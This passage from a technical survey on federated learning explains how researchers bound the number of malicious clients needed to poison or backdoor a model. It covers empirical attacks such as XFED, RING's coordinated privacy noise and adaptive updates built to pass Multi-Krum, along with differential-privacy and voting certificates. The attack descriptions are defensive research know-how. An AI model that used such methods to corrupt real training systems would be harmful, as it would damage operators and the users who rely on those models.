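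## How do researchers estimate attack cost by attacking?

The empirical attack cost, U, is the smallest number of corrupted clients or instances with which an attack that somebody actually tried reached the target. To find it, researchers build a copy of the system and attack it themselves:

1. They fix the target, which consists of a measure, a threshold and the share of training runs in which the attack must succeed.
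2. They choose several attacks, including at least one designed to get past the defence in use.
3. They choose the values of k to test, including 0 to see how the system behaves when nobody attacks it.
4. At each k, they train the model from scratch several times, with a new random seed each time.
5. They report the smallest k at which any of the attacks met the target, along with the number of runs and the level of confidence.

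U is only an upper bound on k*, since a better attack that nobody tried might need fewer clients. Weak attacks, few runs and widely spaced values of k all tend to make U too high, so the system looks harder to attack than it is. These shortcuts are tempting because a thorough search takes so much training. Testing five attacks at ten values of k, with 20 runs of each combination, requires 1,000 complete trainings.

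### How many successes are enough?

Suppose the attack must succeed in more than half of training runs, and with 12 malicious clients it succeeds in 15 out of 20. This could still be luck. If the true success rate were exactly one half, each run would be like tossing a fair coin. There are 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 tosses, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 heads, so the probability of 15 or more successes is 0.021. The probability of 14 or more is 0.058.

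Researchers usually accept a result if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that rule, 15 successes out of 20 are enough to claim that 12 clients meet the target, but 14 (70%) are not.

With so few runs, the rule rejects many attacks that work. An attack with a true success rate of 70% gets 15 or more successes in only 42% of such experiments. The rest of the time, the researcher moves on to a larger k and U comes out too high. With 100 runs, the rule requires 59 successes, and the same attack gets them about 99% of the time. With five runs, the rule requires all five to succeed (probability 1/32, or 0.031), and with four runs no result satisfies it.

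Each complete training run counts as one trial of the attack. Testing a single poisoned model on 10,000 images gives a precise estimate of the attack's success rate on that model, but doesn't show how often the attack would work across repeated training runs.

### Testing several values of k

The 5% limit applies to a single test. Suppose a researcher tests ten values of k, and the attack's true success rate is exactly one half at each. Each value has a 2.1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. Since U is the smallest k that passes, one lucky result can make U lower than k*, in which case U isn't an upper bound.

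The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must pass at 0.5%. This requires at least 17 successes out of 20 (probability 0.0013), since 16 narrowly misses the limit (0.0059). An attack with a true success rate of 90% still passes 87% of the time, but one with a rate of 70% passes only 11% of the time. If the researcher also tries five attacks at each k, there are 50 tests, and each requires at least 18 successes.

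A researcher can avoid the correction by starting at the largest k, working down in an order fixed in advance, and stopping at the first value that fails. To report a k that is too low, the researcher would first have to pass a value where the true success rate is one half or less, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, some attacks work worse with more clients, so the search can stop too early. Alternatively, the researcher can try any values of k in one batch of runs, pick the most promising one, and test only that k with 20 new runs.

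### Attacks on accuracy with 1% to 30% of clients

Readers can sometimes work out U from published experiments that vary the number of malicious clients. *XFED* varies their share from 1% to 30%. Its attack is meant to lower overall accuracy, and its effect is measured as the drop in percentage points, averaged over the final tenth of training rounds.

According to the paper, 5% poisoned clients are enough to "break" five defences on MNIST, while older attacks need 20%. But it doesn't define "break", and it shows most of these results only as curves.

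It does give numbers for SignGuard, a defence that groups updates by their pattern of positive and negative values and keeps the largest group. The server drew 1% of the 10,000 clients each round, and the model sorted shoppers into 100 categories with about 75% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell by 22 points with 5% malicious clients and by 73 points with 20%, which left the model little better than guessing.

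If the target is a loss of 20 points, U is therefore at most 500 clients. For a loss of 50 points, 2,000 clients are enough. The attack may need far fewer, but nobody can tell without a result between 5% and 20%.

Most of the paper's other numbers are for a fixed share of 20%, but they do show how much the choice of attack matters. FLAME is a defence that discards updates lying too far from the rest. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 on MNIST, different attacks on FLAME cost the model anywhere from 3 to 79 points:

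| Attack on FLAME | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| XFED, stronger version | 79 |
| Min-Max | 34 |
| Min-Sum | 15 |
| A Little Is Enough | 11 |
| PoisonedFL | 4 |
| XFED, weaker version | 3 |
| MPAF | 3 |

A team that tried only the older attacks would have found no upper bound at a threshold of 50 points, although 20 clients are enough to reach it. The stronger XFED attack isn't always the most effective. Against the trimmed mean, it lowered the model's performance by 15 points, while an older attack designed for that rule lowered it by 21. The upper bound U should therefore be the smallest number found across several attacks.

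A good attack can also look ineffective if the researcher tunes it badly. The XFED attack has a setting for how far each malicious update departs from an honest one. Against SignGuard, the model lost 81 points at the recommended value of 4. It lost 24 points at 0 and only 5 at 100, where the defence probably recognised and discarded the malicious updates.

*XFED* reports no repeat runs, so it is hard to tell how much of each result is chance. Two of its tables appear to describe the same experiment on MNIST, with the same attack settings and 20% malicious clients. The first table gives a loss of 79 points against FLAME and 81 against plain averaging, while the second gives 75 and 77. This 4-point difference doesn't matter if the threshold is 50, but if it were 78, only the losses in the first table would meet it.

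### Backdoors hidden in privacy noise

Noise that clients add to their updates for privacy also weakens backdoors, and in 2022 this looked like a promising defence. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro simulated 2,400 clients training a model to read handwritten digits, with 24 clients in each round and a single attacker. The backdoor succeeded 88% of the time without a defence, 10% when the clients added noise, and 6% when the server did.

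These success rates are for one attacker, so they give an attack cost only for the undefended system, where U is 1 at a threshold of 50%. With noise, the experiment gives no upper bound, though two attackers or a better attack might have succeeded. Naseri and colleagues also noticed that a backdoor can become more effective if honest clients add noise and the attackers don't.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, looked for better attacks on systems where clients add the noise. Malicious clients weaken their own backdoor if they add noise, but their updates stand out if they don't. In the RING attack, malicious clients coordinate their noise so that it cancels out in the server's average. Each update looks about as noisy as an honest one, but the noise doesn't weaken the backdoor in the model.

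They tested all three attacks on MNIST with ε = 5 and 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. The backdoor's trigger was a white square near the corner of the image. They tried 2, 4 and 6 malicious clients per round, and the table gives the smallest of these numbers at which the backdoor's success rate, averaged over five runs, reached 50%. A dash means the average never reached 50%.

| Defence used with the noise | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise | RING |
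|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSight | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| FLAME | 6 | – | 2 |
| MESAS | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| FreqFed | – | 2 | 2 |
| FLShield | 4 | 4 | 2 |

U is the smallest number in each row, which is 4 for MESAS and 2 for the others. A researcher who tried only the first attack would have reported 4 or 6, and no upper bound for FreqFed. The 2s could also be too high, because nobody tested one malicious client. RING needs at least two, but a single client could attack without the noise.

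These numbers are per round. If the 120 clients take turns in four fixed groups of 30, an attacker who wants two malicious clients in every round has to control eight in total.

Five runs per average are just enough to support some of the claims in the table. Against FreqFed, for example, two clients using RING had an average success rate of 99.95%. If even one run had stayed at or below 50%, the average could not have been higher than 90%, so all five must have passed 50%, as the 5% rule requires. An average close to the 50% threshold is much weaker evidence. Four clients who added noise averaged 55% against Multi-Krum, which could mean that all five runs were near 55%, or that three had high success rates and two had low ones.

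Small differences around a threshold can also produce odd rankings. If the threshold is 90% instead of 50%, U is 4 for the system with no extra defence and 2 for the one with DeepSight. This is probably chance, because the best attacks with two clients succeeded 88.9% of the time without the defence and 90.5% with it. Multi-Krum, however, did seem to help the attacker. When two clients used RING, Multi-Krum kept 99% of the malicious updates and 78% of the honest ones.

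DeepSight also shows why a search that starts from the largest k can fail. When the attackers skipped the noise, DeepSight held the backdoor's success rate to 11% with six attackers, but the rate was 58% with four and 68% with two. A researcher who worked down from six would have stopped there and found no upper bound on that attack's cost.

RING relies on the honest clients' noise to hide the attack, so it can fail when privacy is weaker and there is less noise. With six malicious clients per round, its success rate against FLAME was almost 100% at ε = 5 and 11% at ε = 10. The other two attacks also failed against FLAME at ε = 10, so the experiment gives no upper bound on attack cost for that setting.

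### Attacks designed for the defence

An attack that works well on an undefended system can be a poor test of a defended one. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models with 20 clients that each added their own privacy noise. One task was to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, where random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

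With plain averaging, two malicious clients could raise the error rate from 22% to 90%. Against Multi-Krum, three clients running the same attack left the error rate at about 22%. Wang and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account. It keeps the malicious updates close enough to the centre of the honest ones for Multi-Krum to accept them. With this attack, three clients raised the error rate above 60% under two of the three training protocols in the study.

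If the target is an error rate of 60%, U is therefore 3 out of 20 clients for those two protocols. The researchers found this upper bound only because they tried the adaptive attack. They had set Multi-Krum to tolerate up to eight hostile clients, so that setting did not show how many could ruin the model.

The results for the trimmed mean were similar, although the server discarded the five highest and five lowest values of every parameter. Three clients raised the error rate to as much as 90% on MNIST and above 50% on the clothing pictures. The third protocol, in which clients reduce each parameter to one of two values, resisted the attack better under Multi-Krum. On these two datasets, the attack needed four or five clients to have what the paper calls "a significant impact", which the paper doesn't quantify.

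With 20 clients, each additional malicious client raises the malicious share by 5 percentage points, so the experiment cannot show whether an attack needs 11% of clients or 15%. If success depends on the share of malicious clients, an attacker in a system of 1,000 clients might need to control anywhere from just over 100 to 150.

U also depends on how the data are divided among the clients. In the main experiments, all clients had a similar mix of classes. When the mix was less even, two malicious clients were enough to stop training from converging under Multi-Krum with the first two protocols. Under the trimmed mean, uneven data could instead make the attack less effective. With the most uneven splits, three malicious clients lowered accuracy by only about 10% under one protocol.

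The same study shows why researchers need to test k = 0. Under the third protocol, training was stable at ε = 0.674 and failed at 0.673, with an error rate of about 89%. The extra noise alone seems to have caused the failure. Someone who ran the experiment only with malicious clients present could easily have blamed them for the failure.

### What the attacker knows

The adaptive attack of Wang and colleagues relies on attackers intercepting every honest client's update on its way to the server, which some researchers consider unrealistic. An attacker who cannot eavesdrop may need to control more than three clients.

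Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, assume that attackers know less. Their attackers know which defence the server uses but cannot see honest updates, so they estimate these from the updates their own clients would have sent if honest. The attackers' coordinating server then simulates the defence and picks the malicious updates most likely to get past it.

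Shaaban and colleagues tested this with 5% to 45% malicious clients. One of the defences, MUD-HoG, looks for suspicious patterns in each client's past updates. With 10% malicious clients, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST, from 84% to 68% on the clothing pictures, and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Under this defence, 10% of clients are therefore enough to cut accuracy by 20 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on the clothing pictures. In their simulations, 10% could mean anything from 4 clients out of 40 to 30 out of 300.

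More knowledge can never raise k*, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular attack will do better. In the FLAME comparison, the attackers using Min-Max, Min-Sum and A Little Is Enough could see the updates of all the malicious clients. The XFED attackers shared nothing, yet the stronger version of their attack did more than twice as much damage as any of the others.

An upper bound found with poorly informed attackers also holds for better informed ones. The 500 clients that made the SignGuard system lose 22 points would therefore also be enough for attackers who can eavesdrop. The 3 out of 20 clients under Multi-Krum is an upper bound only for attackers who can see the honest updates.

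## How does differential privacy give a lower bound on attack cost?

Attacks give only the upper bound U. A lower bound needs a proof, and differential privacy can supply one because it limits how much any single client or instance can influence training.

### From one corrupted client to several

Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ in one client (or one instance). A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of models that training could produce,

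Pr[M(D′) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) in E] + δ

E could contain, for example, all models that read a particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign. With ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, which are close to the values in an experiment by Xie and colleagues, each corrupted client can at most multiply the probability of such a model by e^0.63, or about 1.88, and add 0.29 percentage points. If training on clean data produces such a model in 1% of runs, an attacker with one client can raise that to at most 1.88 × 1% + 0.29%, or about 2.2%.

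To extend the guarantee to k clients, imagine that the attacker corrupts them one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and then adds at most δ. Later steps also multiply the δ that earlier steps added. After k steps the factor is e^(kε), and the added term is

δₖ = δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Researchers call this group privacy. It weakens quickly as k grows:

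| Corrupted clients | Factor e^(kε) | Added term δₖ | Most runs that can misread the sign, if 1% do without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.038 | 16% |
| 5 | 23 | 0.074 | 31% |
| 6 | 44 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 7 | 82 | 0.27 | no limit |

If the attacker wants the model to misread a sign in at least half of training runs, the attack cost is therefore at least six clients. With seven clients, the upper limit on the misreading rate exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

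### A bound on the attacker's average loss

Ma and colleagues turned this guarantee into a bound on J, the attack inefficacy. Let C be the attacker's loss for one trained model, so that J is the average of C over training runs. In the simplest case, C is never negative and δ is 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy. The proof has four steps:

1. Pick any number a. The models with C above a form a set, so privacy applies to it: the probability that C exceeds a on clean data is at most e^ε times the probability on data with one corrupted item.
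2. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each a, the probability of exceeding a. The inequality holds at every a, so it also holds for the areas, and J(D) ≤ e^ε × J(D′). One change can therefore cut J by at most a factor of e^ε.
3. The attacker makes k changes one after another, and each can cut J by at most the same factor. After k changes, J is still at least J(D) / e^(kε).
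4. The attack succeeds when J falls to J(D)/τ. That requires e^(kε) to be at least τ, so

k ≥ ln(τ) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to recognise abnormal spines, using the records of 310 orthopaedic patients and ε = 0.1. The attacker wants ten similar abnormal patients classified as normal. To halve its loss J, the attacker has to change at least ln(2)/0.1 ≈ 6.9 records, which rounds up to 7. Cutting the loss tenfold takes at least 24 changed records, and cutting it a hundredfold takes at least 47. These bounds don't depend on the value of J before poisoning, because it cancels out.

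The bound is inversely proportional to ε. In an experiment on wine ratings with ε = 1, halving J takes at least ln(2) = 0.69 records, which rounds up to 1. The operator learns nothing from this bound, because an attacker must change at least one record to have any effect.

### Why δ puts a ceiling on the bound

The usual way to train neural networks privately uses Gaussian noise, which gives a δ above 0. The proof then also needs a maximum for the loss, because otherwise even an event with probability δ could make an unlimited difference to the average. If C is never above C̄, each change can lower J by a factor of e^ε after first taking off C̄δ. Repeating this k times and solving for k gives the following, where r stands for C̄δ/(e^ε − 1):

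k ≥ (1/ε) × ln[ (J + r) / (J/τ + r) ]

Xie and colleagues prove the same bound for federated learning, with k counting clients. On MNIST they use δ = 0.0029 and a loss bound of 0.5. With ε = 0.63 and an assumed clean J of 0.4, the minimum number of clients is:

| Target | Minimum if δ were 0 | Minimum with δ = 0.0029 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve J | 2 | 2 |
| Cut J tenfold | 4 | 4 |
| Cut J a hundredfold | 8 | 7 |
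| Cut J a thousandfold | 11 | 9 |
| Reduce J to 0 | impossible | 9 |

The lower bound never exceeds nine clients, however strict the target. With nine clients, δₖ is 0.955, and multiplying it by the loss bound gives 0.48. This exceeds the clean loss of 0.4, so the guarantee cannot rule out a J of 0. A real attack may still need far more than nine clients.

A smaller δ raises the ceiling. With δ = 0.00001 it would be 18, but the operator can't reduce δ without increasing ε if the amount of noise stays the same.

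The maximum loss also matters. Raising it to 5 while J stays at 0.4 lowers the ceiling to 6. Cross-entropy loss has no natural maximum, so the operator has to cap it. A low cap raises the bound by keeping J close to the maximum, but it also makes the loss a cruder measure of harm. With a cap of 0.5, the loss is the same for every input on which the model gives the attacker's label a probability below 61%.

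The choice of measure can change the bound for the same attack and training procedure. The stop-sign attack raises the share of runs that misread the sign from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50, and lowers the share of correct runs from 99% to 50%, a factor of about 2. Applying the privacy guarantee to the misreading runs gives a minimum of 6 clients, while applying it to the correct runs gives only 2. Both bounds are valid, so the operator can use the higher one. Ma and colleagues' version for negative losses covers the calculation with misreading runs, with a loss of −1 for each of those runs and 0 for the others.

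### Clipping, noise and what counts as one change

For client-level privacy, the server caps the length of each update at S and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σS to the sum of the capped updates. A larger σ gives more privacy. In the MNIST experiment with ε = 0.63, S was 0.7 and σ was 1.8.

The privacy loss ε grows with each round because the server uses the clients' data again. With σ = 2.5, ε was 0.37 after three rounds, 0.40 after four and 0.43 after five. For their certified predictions, Xie and colleagues trained for only three rounds on MNIST and on Sent140, a set of tweets that the model sorts into positive and negative. On CIFAR-10 they trained for one round, starting from a model already trained on similar pictures. A system that trains for hundreds of rounds would need more noise, or a smaller share of clients in each round, to get the same certificate.

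Researchers calculate an upper limit on ε rather than measuring it, so a tighter calculation can raise the lower bound on attack cost without any change to the system. An earlier analysis of instance-level privacy, Dopamine, ignored that the server picks only some clients in each round. Xie and colleagues accounted for this and lowered ε after 200 rounds from 2.70 to 0.87, with 10 of 30 clients taking part in each round. If δ is negligible, this roughly triples the bound for any given target.

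The bound also depends on what counts as one change. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes differential privacy as usually covering the addition or removal of data points. An attacker who hijacks a client does both by replacing an honest update with a malicious one. Adding or removing one capped update moves the server's sum by at most S, but replacing an update with its opposite can move it by 2S.

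Xie and colleagues set the noise for a change of S, but their threat model has existing clients turn malicious. If their ε covers only added or removed clients, each client that turns malicious counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, and the ceiling drops from 9 clients to 5. Their other certified numbers would also roughly halve. The figures below use their ε as reported.

They also argue that the certificates still hold if the server combines private training with another defence, since further processing cannot make a private result less private. That is true of anything the server does after adding the noise, but a rule such as Multi-Krum compares the raw updates beforehand and decides which to keep. One malicious update could change which honest updates enter the sum and move the sum by more than the cap. The original ε would then no longer apply.

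The certificates also don't cover the systems that Li and colleagues attacked, where the clients add the noise and malicious clients can skip it or coordinate it.

### Certifying a single prediction

An operator may care more about particular predictions than about an average loss. Xie and colleagues therefore also certify that the label for a given test input stays the same. F_A and F_B are the confidences of the top label and the runner-up, averaged over training runs.

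With k attackers, group privacy allows F_A to fall to (F_A − δₖ)/e^(kε) at worst, and F_B to rise to e^(kε) × F_B + δₖ. The label cannot change as long as the lowest possible F_A is above the highest possible F_B. This is true for every k strictly below

K = (1/2ε) × ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

The formula has a 2 in front of ε because an attacker could lower one confidence and raise the other at the same time. With ε = 0.63, δ = 0.0029 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, K is about 1.7. The certificate therefore covers one attacker, and changing the label takes at least two. Even with confidences of 1 and 0, K is only about 4.5, so changing the label takes at least five attackers.

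Xie and colleagues report a maximum of about 4 for MNIST at ε = 0.6298, which is close to the ceiling of 4.5. The models must therefore be almost perfectly confident on the best-protected images, and more training or a better model could raise the maximum only slightly at this ε and δ.

In a task with two labels, a better formula could guarantee a prediction against more attackers by using the fact that the confidences add up to 1, which the formula for K ignores. For the earlier prediction with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula allows two attackers to lower the correct label's confidence to 0.25 and raise the wrong label's to 0.36. These cannot both happen. If the wrong label has at most 0.36, the correct one has at least 0.64, and the prediction stays the same.

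With the same ε and δ, a certificate that uses only the limit on the wrong label covers two attackers instead of one, or seven instead of four when the prediction is perfectly confident. The main experiments all have two labels, so this change alone would raise many of the certified numbers.

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues derive another certificate from Rényi differential privacy, which measures the difference between two distributions of models in another way. This certificate protects the label that training produces most often, instead of the one with the highest average confidence, which is closer to what an operator who trains only once wants to know. But the privacy term triples with each additional attacker, so it is 81 times as large for four. There is also no simple formula for K, so the operator can only check whether a particular number of attackers is covered. *Provable Robustness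 against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) continued work on certificates of this general kind.

### Why stricter privacy can certify less

If the clean J stays the same, a smaller ε always gives a higher lower bound on the number of attackers needed to cut it. Certified predictions are different because they also depend on how confident the model is, and a smaller ε requires more noise. The following table combines the accuracies that Xie and colleagues measured on MNIST with the values that follow from the formulas:

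| ε | Accuracy without an attack | K for a perfectly confident prediction | Minimum clients for a tenfold cut in J, if clean J is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 73% | 8.4 | 8 |
| 0.42 | 89% | 6.2 | 6 |
| 0.63 | 97% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1.85 | 99.6% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4.89 | 99.7% | 1.1 | 1 |

The top K of 8.4 is not achievable in practice. At ε = 0.28, a prediction needs an average confidence of about 94% to reach a K of 4.5, which a perfectly confident prediction gets at ε = 0.63. A model that labels only 73% of images correctly is unlikely to be that confident about many of them.

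A useless model can do very well in the last column. A training procedure that ignores its data and picks parameters at random has an ε of 0, and no number of attackers can change its J. Any report of the bound on J should therefore include the model's accuracy. The clean J can also change when the operator adds noise, so the "always" applies only if the clean J stays at 0.4.

The ε that certifies predictions against the most attackers is about 0.63 on MNIST, 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on the tweets. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell planes from birds, accuracy at that ε was only 64%, compared with 82% without differential privacy. On the tweets it was about 55%, down from 64%. Random guessing would get 50% on either task, so an operator would not want to use the model that tolerates the most attackers.

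The best ε also depends on how many attackers the operator wants to cover. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy for two attackers was highest at about 0.24, where 73% of predictions were correct without an attack. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Xie and colleagues measured certified accuracy at four larger values of ε:

| ε | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at 2 attackers | Certified at 3 | Certified at 5 |
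|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85% | 49% | 22% | 0.4% |

Stricter privacy helps throughout here, because lowering ε from 0.77 to 0.32 reduces accuracy by only three points. Even so, with two attackers among 200 clients, more than half of the test images have no guarantee. Even a perfectly confident prediction has a K of only 3.9 at ε = 0.77 and 4.4 at ε = 0.65, so the zeros in the last column were inevitable for those two settings. These are limits on what the method can prove, and the attacks that Xie and colleagues ran did much less damage.

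Certification is harder when data are uneven, meaning that clients hold different mixes of labels and different amounts of data. The private model becomes less accurate, the gap between F_A and F_B narrows, and the largest certified number of attackers falls. The best ε also changes, but not in a consistent direction. On MNIST it was about 0.62 with even data, 0.28 with moderately uneven data and 0.41 with the most uneven data. On CIFAR-10 the values were 0.14, 0.14 and 0.24, in the same order. An operator would have to search for the best ε again after any large change in the clients' data.

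Two systems with the same ε can also have different certificates. Xie and colleagues compared four ways of capping updates. One fixed cap for the whole update gave a certificate against the most attackers on MNIST, while caps set at the median length of the clients' updates did better on CIFAR-10 and the tweets. The calculation of ε leaves out the little that the median reveals about the clients, so the certificates for those caps cover slightly too many attackers.

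With ten labels instead of two, the models needed a larger ε to stay reasonably accurate, and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

### A thousand models for one certificate

F_A and F_B are averages over every model that training could produce, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a neural network. Xie and colleagues estimate them by training 1,000 models from scratch, and they estimate J by training 100.

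An estimate can be too favourable by chance, so a strict certificate needs a safety margin. Xie and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of O values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the truth. With probability 1 − ψ, the estimate is too high by no more than

√( ln(1/ψ) / (2O) )

For 99% confidence and 1,000 models, this margin is 0.048. It is subtracted from F_A and added to F_B, so even if all 1,000 models are perfectly confident, F_A is at most 0.952 and F_B is at least 0.048. This lowers the ceiling on K from 4.5 to about 2.3, and the certificate covers two attackers instead of four. The reported MNIST maximum of about 4 comes from estimates without this margin, so it is not strictly proven.

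Training more models would raise the ceiling only slowly, to about 3.2 with 10,000 models. A statistical bound designed for averages close to 0 or 1 would be more efficient. If all 1,000 models are perfectly confident, such a bound puts the true average above 0.995 with 99% confidence, and K rises to about 3.8.

Retraining also uses up privacy. Each model draws on the same clients' data, so by the standard rule 1,000 models with ε = 0.63 have a combined ε of 630, which gives the clients no meaningful privacy. The robustness certificate still uses 0.63, because it concerns the average result of a single training run. An operator who wants both privacy and a certificate has to train fewer models and accept less confidence in the certificate. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues trained 70 models with ε = 0.145, for a combined ε of about 10. They could certify robustness against up to about four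 attackers, but with only 80% confidence.

The simulation required modest computing time. A training round on the tweets took 6.11 seconds with privacy and 6.06 without, so training 1,000 private models for three rounds each would take about five hours on one machine. Once the models had made their predictions, calculating the certificates took 0.04 seconds. In a system of real phones, the clients would have to take part again each time a model was retrained.

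The operator may not know whether the clients in those training runs were honest. This matters less for certified predictions, because the privacy guarantee covers replacing malicious clients with honest ones as well as the reverse. Suppose the operator computes a K of 3.4 from data that three malicious clients have already poisoned. Since three is less than K, replacing those clients with honest ones would leave the label the same, so the attackers cannot have changed it.

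## What other certificates bound attack cost from below?

Differential privacy limits how far a hostile client can shift one shared model. Voting certificates instead rely on training many models. A hostile client can completely ruin any model it helps train, but most of the models are trained without it.

### Votes between groups of clients

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits the clients into separate groups, and each group trains its own model by ordinary federated learning. Each model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. The server assigns clients to groups with a hash, a fixed formula that turns each user ID into a group number. Clients can't change their IDs after registration, so each one stays in its group and can change at most one vote.

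Suppose 50 groups classify a photo, and 36 vote for "cat", 9 for "dog" and 5 for other labels. At worst, a malicious client changes one "cat" vote to "dog", which cuts the lead of 27 by two. After 13 such changes, "cat" still wins by 23 to 22. A fourteenth would put "dog" ahead by 23 to 22, so the attack cost for this prediction is at least 14. In general, the number of malicious clients the certificate covers is half the lead, rounded down. If the lead is even and the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, it covers one fewer.

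This proof makes no assumption about how the malicious clients behave, so it covers model poisoning in any number of rounds. It does require reproducible training, so Cao and colleagues fix the random seed. A group without attackers then always produces the same model and vote.

They tested the method on MNIST with 1,000 clients and 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 81%, which is the share of test images that were labeled correctly and whose labels no attack by 100 clients could change. When the clients held uneven mixes of digits, certified accuracy was at most 74%. The privacy-based certificates for MNIST covered at most about 4 of 200 clients, and only for telling 0s from 1s.

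The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. With two clients per group on average, a typical model trains on about 120 images. That is enough for handwritten digits, but probably not for harder tasks, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 used only 20 groups. With more groups, the system can tolerate more attackers but is less accurate when nobody attacks.

Clients need not do more work than in ordinary federated learning. In the test with uneven data, certified accuracy was already 73% when each client did as much work as it would for a single shared model. The server, however, has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

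### Random subsets of clients

An earlier method, which Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) proposed in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, trains each model on a random subset of clients. The subsets can overlap, so one client may influence several votes. The proof therefore considers every possible subset and asks what share of them contains an attacker. With n clients, m of them malicious, and subsets of size s, that share is

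1 − C(n − m, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s clients from n. With 20 malicious clients among 1,000 and subsets of 10, it is about 18%. In the worst case, all those models switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner keeps its place if it leads by more than 37 percentage points. With 500 models, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% for these 20 attackers.

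The server cannot train a model on every possible subset of 1,000 clients, so it estimates the shares of votes from a random sample of subsets and subtracts a safety margin. With a small sample, the margin is so large that no guarantee remains. *FLCert* includes this random variant and tests it on motion data from the smartphones of 30 people. With 15 models, it could not certify any predictions. Even if all 15 agree, the server can conclude only that at least about 37% of all possible models would agree, which is not a majority.

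With 500 models trained on pairs of clients, the random variant could certify some predictions against up to 8 malicious clients out of 30. But 30 clients form only 435 different pairs, so training one model on each pair would have required fewer models and made the estimate and its margin unnecessary.

The random variant can cover more attackers than separate groups. With 1,000 clients and 500 models that all agree, separate groups give a guarantee against at most 250 attackers, because each attacker might be in a different group. Random pairs raise that limit to about 270, even after the safety margin, because some pairs contain two attackers, who can still change only one vote between them. When there are few attackers, separate groups certify more predictions because they need no margin.

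### Where voting certificates are too cautious

The proof assumes that one malicious client controls its group's vote. This is realistic for a group of two that uses plain averaging, because a model poisoner can send any numbers. The assumption is much too pessimistic for a group of 20 that takes the median of each parameter, but the certificate doesn't cover any more attackers in that case. Cao and colleagues acknowledge in *FLCert* that they use no knowledge of the training algorithm, and they prove that the bound can't be improved without such knowledge.

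The proof also assumes that the malicious clients are in the groups most useful to the attacker. In the example with 50 groups, an attacker who hijacks clients at random would need about 22 on average instead of 14, since some would share a group and others would be in groups that already vote for "dog". The figure of 22 applies only if the attacker can't choose which clients to hijack.

More slack appears when researchers add up guarantees for many inputs. Certified accuracy at k attackers is usually a count of the inputs that are safe when considered one at a time, as if the attacker could pick a different set of clients for each. In reality, the same attackers have to do all the damage. Suppose that groups A, B and C classify three images, with two possible labels:

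| Image | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |

The majority vote labels all three images correctly. One malicious client in a suitable group could flip any one of them, so the usual count gives a certified accuracy of 0. But an attacker in group A can't flip image 2, because A already votes for the wrong label there. For the same reason, an attacker in B can't flip image 3, and one in C can't flip image 1. Whichever group the attacker is in, at least one image stays correctly labeled.

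A collective certificate bounds how many predictions a single attack can change at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, developed one for bagging, in which many models train on samples of the data and then vote. They give each training instance a variable that is 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 if not, cap the sum at k, and look for the largest number of predictions that can change. This problem is NP-hard, so they split the test inputs into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the results. The resulting guarantee is weaker but still valid, and with batches of one input it is the same as certifying each input separately.

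In ordinary bagging, one instance can also be in many samples. If an instance can be in 5 of 50 samples, six well-chosen instances may reach 30 models, and a majority is then no longer safe. The paper therefore proposes assigning instances to samples by hashing. This works less well for instances than for clients with fixed IDs, because altering an instance changes its hash and can move it to another sample, so one altered instance can affect two models. If each instance belongs to one sample, a vote of 36 to 9 is safe against 13 added or removed instances, but against only 6 altered ones.

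### Noise on the shared model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) needs only one training run. After averaging the updates in each round, the server scales the model down if its parameters are too large overall, then adds Gaussian noise. When training ends, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions for each test input.

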